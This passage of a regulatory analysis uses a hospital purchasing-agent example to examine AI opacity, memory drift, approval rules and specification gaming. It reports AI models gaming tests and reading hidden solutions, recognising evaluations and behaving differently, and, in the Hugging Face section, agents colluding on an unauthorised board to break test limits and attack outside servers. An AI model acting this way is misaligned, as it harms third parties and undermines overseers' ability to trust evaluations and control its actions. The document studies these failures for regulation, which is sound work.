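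So a model's internals can contain information that its text leaves out. But a probe is narrow, because someone has to decide what it should look for and collect examples to train it on. If the hospital suspects that its agent favours suppliers at the top of a list, a probe for list order might help confirm this, but it would not reveal that the agent was responding to the colour of the suppliers' logos.

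Developers also use broader inspection methods. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. This finding would matter to a regulator deciding whether an incident was an innocent error, but it falls well short of fully explaining why the model acted.

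### Tracing behaviour and correcting faults

Safety engineers usually assume that a reviewer can trace a system's behaviour to a requirement. An auditor of the hospital's old stock program could match the 500-box rule to a line of code and to a test of that line. If the hospital tells its agent to treat small suppliers fairly, the auditor can read the instruction and count the orders, but has to guess how the instruction affected them, because no identifiable part of the model carries it out.

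The assumption still holds for the ordinary software around the model. If that software blocks every payment above £500, a reviewer can trace the limit whatever the model does. Developers could therefore move the most important limits from the model into code, although some limits, such as "treat small suppliers fairly", are hard to write as code.

Engineers also assume that they can find the cause of a failure and correct it. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, studied hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They assumed that the company had handed over its documentation, training data and logs, and found that an expert would still face serious technical difficulties in proving what went wrong. (Proof of causation in court raises further problems, which belong with liability.)

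Developers can sometimes reduce a fault without finding its cause. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated third parties in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Without knowing why Astra still did this in two runs, nobody could say which other situations would produce the same behaviour.

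### When the test is not like the job

Approval also relies on test results to predict how a system will behave in use. Statistical learning supports this when the test cases and the real ones come from the same source. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that performance often drops when the real cases differ even slightly from the test cases. Image-recognition systems, for example, can fail to recognise an object in new lighting or against a new background. Engineers who know why a product works can often judge which changes in conditions will matter, but with an opaque system they may have to test each change.

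A model that detects a test creates a worse problem, because the test itself then affects its behaviour. Rost calls this adversarial opacity and argues that disclosing the weights and training records would not solve it. Running more tests doesn't help either if the model detects them all.

The clearest recent demonstration comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that offered a chance to cheat, but in 7% after peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

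Professional evaluators have the same worry. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra before its release. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Anthropic declined to report full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

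A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic had an investigator examine Claude Mythos 5.2's internals during automated safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, the findings linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because without this information a regulator could not use the 43% figure to adjust a test score.

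Test recognition sometimes has little effect on a model's behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Test recognition can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's exercises might be simulated, and if it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the exercises overstate the danger. AISI is still investigating. Regulators therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that a system will always behave worse in real use.

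### People are opaque too

Defenders of opaque systems can point out that hospitals have always employed buyers whose brains nobody can inspect. The law does not require a neuroscientific account of their decisions. The Law Commission uses the example of a visa official, who should consider an applicant's relationship with their partner but not the applicant's hair colour. Someone who challenges the decision can ask the official what mattered and compare the answer with other evidence.

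The comparison is an argument against any rule that demands a complete explanation. People forget, rationalise and lie, and a dozen staff may each remember only some of an organisation's reasons, so it would be odd to ban a system for opacity that the hospital tolerates in its purchasing department.

It works less well as a reason to treat the two alike. The official's answer is useful because we have long experience of how people make mistakes, colleagues can contradict the official, and the official could lose their job for lying. A model's account has little of this support, and the hint experiments show that it can omit the deciding factor. Human errors are also more varied, whereas 200 hospitals that use the same model may all have the same hidden fault.

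An investigator can give a model the same visa application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's hair colour, and compare the decisions. The same test would not work on an official who remembers the first application. It would not explain how the model decides, but it could show whether hair colour made a difference, which is often the legal question.

Wood and Rebera offer the related reply that people with good judgement and a basic knowledge of an opaque system can use it responsibly. In their example, security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human operator checks the footage and sees no weapon. If the same software were in an autonomous weapon beyond the range of its operator's signal, nobody could stop the mistake. Their reply is therefore strongest for the purchasing agent that needs approval for every order, provided the manager reads the orders. With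 the budget agent, people can use good judgement mostly in deciding whether to use it and how much it may spend.

### Approval without explanation

Medicine seems to offer a precedent. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors know from trials and long experience that it helps many patients. They also know what harm it can do, and they monitor its level in patients' blood.

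A similar approach already works for narrow AI. According to Rost, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The agency reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness, collects reports of harm after release, and can order recalls. However, most of these devices do one task with a fixed algorithm, and none of them used generative AI. A general-purpose agent may do thousands of different tasks. It may also recognise that it is in a trial, so its behaviour there may not match its behaviour after release, whereas lithium is the same substance in the trial and in the pharmacy.

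Statistical evidence can help compare the safety of two models without an explanation of how either works. OpenAI, for example, simulated its coding agent, Codex, using 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce that turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), which is good evidence that Astra was the safer of the two on this kind of work.

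The simulation also tested for a worse problem, actions that formed part of a broader misaligned plan, and found none. Such actions could still occur in use at a rate too low to show up in the sample. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which here is about one in 18,000, so the data can't exclude a rate that high with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handled a million tasks would produce about 55 cases.

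Even that bound holds only if the monitor misses nothing and the simulated tasks resemble future ones. When another model was shown a real run and a simulated Astra run, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, and Sol did so in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this could not remove cases where a model recognised the test without saying so. The results also provide little evidence about how a hospital agent that buys gloves would behave.

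Logs of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they are available only once the system is in use. They are most useful when the action alone shows that something is wrong. OpenAI found that a monitor could detect many highly destructive actions without access to any reasoning, but that deliberate underperformance could look just like an honest mistake. In the hospital example, a log would quickly show a payment to an unknown account, and the manager could switch the agent off without knowing why it paid. But if the agent had been choosing slightly worse suppliers for a year, each order in the log might look reasonable.

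## How do systems change after deployment, and what does that do to approval and testing?

Most safety approval assumes that people use the same product that the regulator approved. Regulators can rely on trials of lithium partly because the tablets in the pharmacy contain the same substance as the tablets in the trial. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that AI systems differ from medicines and aircraft in this respect, because companies update them often and an approved system may behave quite differently after an update. A system's behavior can also change without an update, as when the hospital's purchasing agent starts buying differently.

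### Five routes of change

Many deployed models have weights that stay fixed during use. An agent built on such a model can still behave differently if its instructions, saved notes or tool results change, because these are part of the model's input.

| Route | Who causes it | Who can see it | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or replacing the model | Developer, or an integrator that switches models | Whoever made the change; others if told | Yes |
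| Fine-tuning | Integrator | Integrator; the developer if it hosts the training | Yes |
| Stored memory | The agent, from what people and other software send it | Anyone with access to the notes | No |
| New instructions or tools | Integrator or operator | Whoever made the change; others if told | No |
| Altered surroundings | Suppliers, staff, other software | Often nobody, until results change | No |

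If the agent reaches its model over the internet, the developer may be able to replace the model without the hospital doing anything. In 2024, a consultancy for makers of medical software asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch such an unannounced change, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

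Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the integrator's own examples, such as past hospital orders. The model in the product then differs slightly from the one the developer tested.

Memory works differently because the software around the model saves notes and adds them to the text that the model reads later. The notes are often in plain language, but someone at the hospital would still have to work out the combined effect of several hundred of them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeatedly summarising notes can change the strength of a preference, so "the ward prefers nitrile gloves" might eventually become "the ward accepts only nitrile gloves". An agent can also learn a clumsy workaround and keep using it after a better method becomes available.

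A change to a system's instructions or settings may look too minor to report. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job candidates. This may change the risks to applicants, even though the code and training data stay the same.

To show how altered surroundings can affect a system, Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates how risky surgery would be for a patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients, the ward alarms may get worse, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues concluded in *Assured Autonomy* (2020) that evidence of safety is useful only in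 the setting it was produced for, and autonomous systems work in settings that keep changing.

### Evidence that memory changes behaviour

A change in an agent's surroundings can look like an effect of its memory. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an e-mail agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Safety violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over time whether or not the agent had memory. The e-mails had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

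The researchers fed agents about 4,000 routine interactions from a simulated medical practice and about as many from a simulated university office. To isolate the effect of memory, they tested the agent on the same 40 requests after every 200 interactions, using a copy of its memory that could not store anything new. They counted a violation only if the agent acted unsafely with memory, the same model acted safely without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in memory.

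Violations generally increased as memory grew, although nobody had attacked the agents or planted malicious notes. Several memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. In one case, an agent read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It stored this as a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

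These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use because the researchers chose kinds of requests that had already made at least one design fail. Rates for randomly chosen requests were lower but showed the same upward trend. The measure also doesn't count cases where memory prevented a violation, although agents with memory committed more violations overall in a separate comparison.

The researchers also gave 20 software tasks to agents that keep their notes in text files on the user's computer. As the researchers added harmless, unrelated notes, up to 20,000 tokens, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, a difference of four tasks that could partly be chance. None of the agents flagged its own unsafe behaviour.

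Memory can also affect ordinary choices. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 105 scenarios in which a stored preference, such as being careful with money, did not apply to the task. Such preferences made the agents' tool settings worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. This was another stress test, since the researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios. The purchasing agent might remember that the manager dislikes paying for fast delivery, and choose slow delivery for a ward that has run out of gloves.

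*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports the largest change in a safety measure. After a coding agent accumulated memories of its earlier work, it refused harmful instructions 45% less often, and attacks on it succeeded 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. All of these results come from experiments, so it is unclear how often agents in real workplaces change this much.

### Runtime behavioural drift

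Nannini and colleagues use the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes in how an agent acts while it is in use. They distinguish three mechanisms, including adaptation that the provider expected and continued learning that updates the weights. They see no legal problem with expected adaptation, such as choosing a tool from a documented list, if the provider tested and documented it before release. Continued learning may require a new assessment if the provider did not plan for it.

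They consider the third kind, "emergent" drift, the hardest. An agent might find new ways to combine its tools, build up memories that gradually change what it does, or learn to avoid oversight. The purchasing agent would drift this way if its notes on late deliveries slowly led it to stop using small suppliers.

Drift is difficult to prove because agents also vary at random. If an agent chooses a different supplier on Tuesday than it did on Monday, the cause could be a new note or chance. Nannini and colleagues want providers to save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules so they can rerun an earlier version and compare. Without such records, they argue, nobody can tell whether the agent still matches the version that passed its assessment, and a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on sale in the EU. They wrote this in April 2026, when they expected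 the high-risk duties to apply sooner. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), those duties now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

### How much evidence does a change undo?

Suppose the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that its agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders. The formula that gave a bound for OpenAI's Codex simulation also gives the number of orders to test. Setting (1 − 1/10,000)^n to at most 5% gives

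n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

The hospital therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials in total. Giving the agent the same 40 requests 750 times each would also produce 30,000 results, but they would be much weaker evidence because the trials would not be independent.

The calculation applies only to a system that does not change. After a material change, the 30,000 results come from an earlier version of the agent, and the hospital needs a reason to think they still apply. It may have a good one if the integrator only corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions. With a new model, the hospital would struggle to justify relying on the old results, because nobody can calculate from the weights which behaviours have stayed the same.

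A smaller retest can detect a large rise in the failure rate. If the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But if it only doubled, to 2 in 10,000, the same retest would have a 55% chance of showing no failures.

Daily changes make the problem much worse. At 100 orders a day, the hospital would need 300 days to collect 30,000 results, by which time the agent's memory would have changed 300 times. If the agent made no mistakes in a single day's orders, the hospital could rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The integrator could simulate 30,000 orders every night, but at 10p each that would cost £3,000 a night, and the agent might detect the simulation.

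### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company takes on the provider's duties.

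According to Schnurr, existing EU product guidance lets companies skip retesting anything that a modification did not affect. This works well for a machine with separate brakes and lights, but much less well for a model whose weights each contribute to many unrelated outputs.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and documented it. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of periodic retraining, where the provider has defined which updates it will allow and how much it expects performance to change.

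Schnurr applies these rules to software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs at a retailer. If the retailer also used it, with new data and video analysis, to judge existing staff for promotion, this would probably be a substantial modification. If the vendor replaced the underlying model, the classification would depend on whether the first assessment had anticipated the change. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as regulators will accept. The European Commission plans to issue guidelines, and Schnurr suggests including lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications.

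Suppose the purchasing agent also checks whether self-employed suppliers are creditworthy, so that it probably counts as high-risk. Each evening, it saves notes about which suppliers seem unreliable. The provider knew that the notes would change but could not know what they would contain. If stating that "the agent keeps notes on suppliers" is enough to satisfy the exception, the exception will cover almost anything the notes lead the agent to do. If the provider must also foresee the notes' effects, the agent may need a new assessment every day. It is also unclear whether saving notes counts as learning when the weights stay fixed.

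The EU's general test for software updates fits even less well. One of its conditions is that someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service, but Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent can change without being distributed again.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, a paper on AI agents in lending, proposes a way to make change predictable. The system may change only its harness, meaning the software and instructions around the model. It does so using a fixed set of permitted edits and a fixed rule for accepting them, so the provider can document in advance every version the system could reach.

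The hospital's provider could do something similar by replacing free-text notes with a form that records only the supplier and each delivery's due date and arrival date. It could then test in advance how the agent responds to suppliers with very good and very bad records. The agent would lose useful notes such as "this depot closes early on Fridays", but that loss is probably acceptable when it is judging people's credit.

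### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA allows something similar for medical devices that use AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what their effects will be. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each. For example, a company whose software reads chest X-rays might get approval to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version reaches a stated accuracy before release.

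*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls these plans "the regulatory hinge" for medical agents that keep changing. That seems optimistic for agents with memory. The plans depend on someone developing and testing a change before releasing it, but an agent can write a note and use it immediately.

If the purchasing agent were a medical device, a plan could require the integrator to test new notes before the agent uses them. The agent could write to a draft memory during the day, and the integrator could test a copy overnight, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. The agent would start using the draft the next morning only if the copy passed. This would catch common faults but not rare ones, since 40 independent tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7%.

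The FDA is now considering other approaches, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that current rules require manufacturers to verify a device again when they change its design, but generative AI may drift without any distinct change. The FDA's paper suggests repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of a device's outputs. The FDA also asks what to do when a model's developer, rather than the device manufacturer, causes a change.

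The paper's boldest idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to companies that would benefit, strongly supports this. Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed such a trade-off in principle before but has been reluctant to use it. The paper sets no policy. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

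Monitoring a sample of outputs is a weak replacement for testing when failures are rare. If a device makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 10,000 outputs and clinicians review 1 output in 100, the device will make about 100 such mistakes per million outputs, and clinicians will see one of them on average.

### Frozen configurations in aviation

Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design, and manufacturers need approval to change it. Engin and Hand draw the contrast a little too sharply, because aircraft do change, though through a controlled process. American rules treat a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major, and a sufficiently extensive redesign needs a new certificate.

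For the purchasing agent, this approach would mean freezing the model version, instructions, tools and memory together. The 30,000 trials would then remain good evidence as long as the agent's surroundings stayed similar. But the agent would keep ordering from a supplier that had delivered late six times in a row, because it could not remember the delays. The integrator could compromise by testing and releasing a new memory every three months. Even then, the suppliers would keep changing, and the integrator could keep the old model only as long as the developer offered it.

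### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring suits an agent with a daily memory better than the other approaches do, because it does not depend on anyone announcing a change. Besides the snapshots, Nannini and colleagues propose that providers compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour at assessment, and reassess the agent when the difference passes a set threshold.

Finding the cause of a change can take a lot of computation. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes the direct method, which is to neutralise the memories the agent retrieved one at a time and replay the rest of the task after each. If the purchasing agent takes 40 steps to place an order and consults ten notes at each step, this could mean 400 replays for one order. The hospital could do this after a serious incident but not for every routine order.

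Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a cheaper monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the agent responds. It caught 97% of violations in the simulated medical practice and 98% in the university office. But their reported scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, and a purchasing manager who received that many might start ignoring the warnings.

The hospital could also track simple figures, such as the average price of gloves and each supplier's share of orders. Comparing each month only with the month before could miss a gradual decline, because an agent that gets 1% worse every month will be about 27% worse after two years. Comparing each month with the results at approval could reveal that decline, but glove prices may also have risen for everyone. To tell whether the agent has changed or only the market has, the hospital could run a saved copy of the approved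 agent on the same orders, without letting it buy anything, and compare what the two versions choose.

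## Why are goals hard to specify, and what does that do to safety requirements?

The hospital could run a saved copy of the approved purchasing agent beside the current one to check whether the agent has changed, but this would not show whether either version buys what the hospital wants. To judge that, somebody has to state what the hospital wants. The instruction may omit something that matters, training may reward a measurable stand-in for the real aim, or the system may learn a different aim from the one training rewarded.

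### The cheapest gloves

Suppose the hospital tells the agent to buy gloves at the lowest price. Suppose also that the integrator trained the agent on past orders and rewarded it for every delivery that arrived by the promised date. Three suppliers make offers:

| Supplier | Price per 1,000 gloves | Gloves that tear | Cost per 1,000 usable gloves | Promised delivery | Orders on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
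| A | £30 | 40% | £50.00 | 14 days | 99% |
| B | £36 | 4% | £37.50 | 3 days | 95% |
| C | £39 | 2.5% | £40.00 | 2 days | 90% |

Supplier A has the lowest price, but because many of its gloves tear, the hospital pays £30 / 0.6 = £50 for every 1,000 usable gloves. The instruction omitted quality. If the hospital asks for the lowest cost per usable glove instead, Supplier B is the best choice.

The better instruction doesn't change the reward. Supplier A is rarely late because it allows itself two weeks to deliver, so an agent that had learned to seek on-time deliveries would still favour it, and the ward would wait longest for its gloves. On-time delivery was a reasonable stand-in while every supplier promised delivery in two or three days. The hospital can't easily correct this, because the integrator chose the reward and the hospital may never have seen it.

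One episode from OpenAI's training runs involved both failures. The company asked an agent to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took administrator control of its computer and changed the time that way. The instruction had not mentioned staying within the site, and the agent received its reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

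### Learning the wrong aim

A system can also learn the wrong aim from a sensible reward. If the best supplier had come first in the catalogue in every training example, the agent might have learned to pick the first entry. It would do well until someone sorted the catalogue by name. Researchers have seen this in a simple game, where a program earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. It learned to run to that end, whether or not the coin was there.

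*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for a more worrying version, in which a model learns to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and an authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred another. The second copy's documents swapped the preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the model used a style when the grader preferred it. In one comparison, the gap was 86 percentage points for a model that another group had deliberately trained to cheat, and 33 for the original model.

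They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences among other authorities changed little. Whether the late version kept a promise to a supervisor not to use a restricted tool also depended on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. O3 is now an old model, and the version OpenAI released did have safety training, so the result shows what reward training can produce but is much weaker evidence about current products.

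### People work from incomplete instructions too

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation, and almost all contracts are incomplete. If a hospital orders 10,000 gloves from a British company and the contract doesn't mention quality, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 fills the gap by requiring goods sold by a business to be of satisfactory quality. Custom and shared understanding fill other gaps. An experienced buyer knows that nurses need gloves in different sizes, and can call the ward when in doubt.

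Some of this carries over to AI. Large language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about law, business and nursing, so nobody needs to tell a good one that gloves shouldn't tear. In an old textbook example, a machine told to end human suffering does so by killing everyone. It would have to misread an instruction that any current chatbot can interpret correctly. Leaving something out of an instruction is therefore probably less of a problem than it was when Scherer wrote in 2016.

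An agent may still not act on that understanding. A human buyer who exploits a gap can lose a job, a reputation or a lawsuit. An agent doesn't face these risks, so its training has to make it act on what it understands, and training may have rewarded something else. Reed and colleagues also reject the simple comparison with employees because agents are harder to predict. An agent may confuse correlation with causation or tolerate more risk than its user would, and the user may have no easy way to notice or correct this.

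### How often do models game their tests?

Researchers call it "specification gaming" or "reward hacking" when a model satisfies the letter of a task but defeats its purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured this on 89 computing tasks by leaving a folder with the solution and the tests where the agent could find it. Software recorded every time an agent opened those files, so detecting cheating did not depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning. Five agents attempted every task, first with no warning and then with each of four increasingly specific warnings.

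| Model | No warning | "Avoid any hacking vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Do not open solutions or tests" | "Do not read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

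(The column headings paraphrase the warnings.)

The behavior in the first column is arguably not cheating. A notice in the folder described its contents as reference solutions and tests, but didn't forbid anyone to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the answer, used it, told the user so and offered to redo the work without it. But a student who found the answer sheet in an exam room would know not to look, because custom normally fills such gaps in the rules.

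The second column matters most for regulation. Roth and colleagues consider its condition the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name loopholes that nobody has discovered. This general warning against cheating cut the rate by roughly half for four models but did not help with Gemini. All the figures are lower bounds, since the software detected only the shortcut the researchers planted.

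How often a model cheats depends on the benchmark. When Roth and colleagues gave four of these models a different benchmark, in which the tests contradicted the instructions, the models gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks. On a third benchmark, they gamed at most 2%. A legal limit on "the rate of specification gaming" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the benchmark.

Models seem to cheat more on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues found this, and so did Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, who gave nine coding models 20 hard programming tasks, three times each. Gui had removed the published solutions and blocked the internet, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model looked for one, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the project's records for later versions, and some searched the whole computer. Gui's definition of cheating is probably too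 broad, since it can count listing the installed software, which programmers do for ordinary reasons. But users are also least able to check the results of hard tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behaviour in tests of hacking skill, where the rules limit what an agent may attack. All five models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to break the rules at least some of the time. Each model had 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

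AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal. That is encouraging, since developers can change their training methods.

### What training has made worse, and better

Training on measurable rewards seems to increase specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings, five of which don't involve programming. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often when customers are angry.

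They compared four pairs of openly available models, where the second of each pair was the first after further reward-based training in reasoning. Gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent in the second model. On average, it rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training uses programming tasks, so this difference fits the explanation that models carry over habits from training. However, part of the increase occurred because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Most of the models date from 2025.

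Other training has reduced misbehaviour. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI taught two models to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which the model withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI's newer models have improved further on some measures, but GPT-6 Astra mentioned testing so often that nobody knows how much of its improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

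### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified weakness and that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore broke a limit that OpenAI had stated.

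ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be beaten in the intended way, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks set up an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and obtained limited internal data and four private collections of code.

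About 95% of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but expected a scorer to read their records and reject improperly obtained flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved the agents' scores.

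METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating. So ignorance doesn't explain their behaviour either. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 already active on the board joined.

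OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings, and that rewards had reinforced this. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. This is OpenAI's own explanation, and METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse far more records than they could read.

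OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. One of its teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of what that team had seen. In response, the company locked away the research model, paused reward-based training on its latest models intended for release, and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

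The incident is weaker evidence about products that people can buy, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had given some agents far more computation than its customers get. In later tests, attempts to compromise other systems could be over 100 times rarer when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Still, AISI had a similar incident on a smaller scale. It accidentally set an impossible task, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, but failed.

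### What a passed test proves

Safety engineers generally assume that they can write down correct behaviour and verify that a system follows it. They can do both for the hospital's old 500-box rule, because a tester can set the stock to 499 and check whether the system follows the rule.

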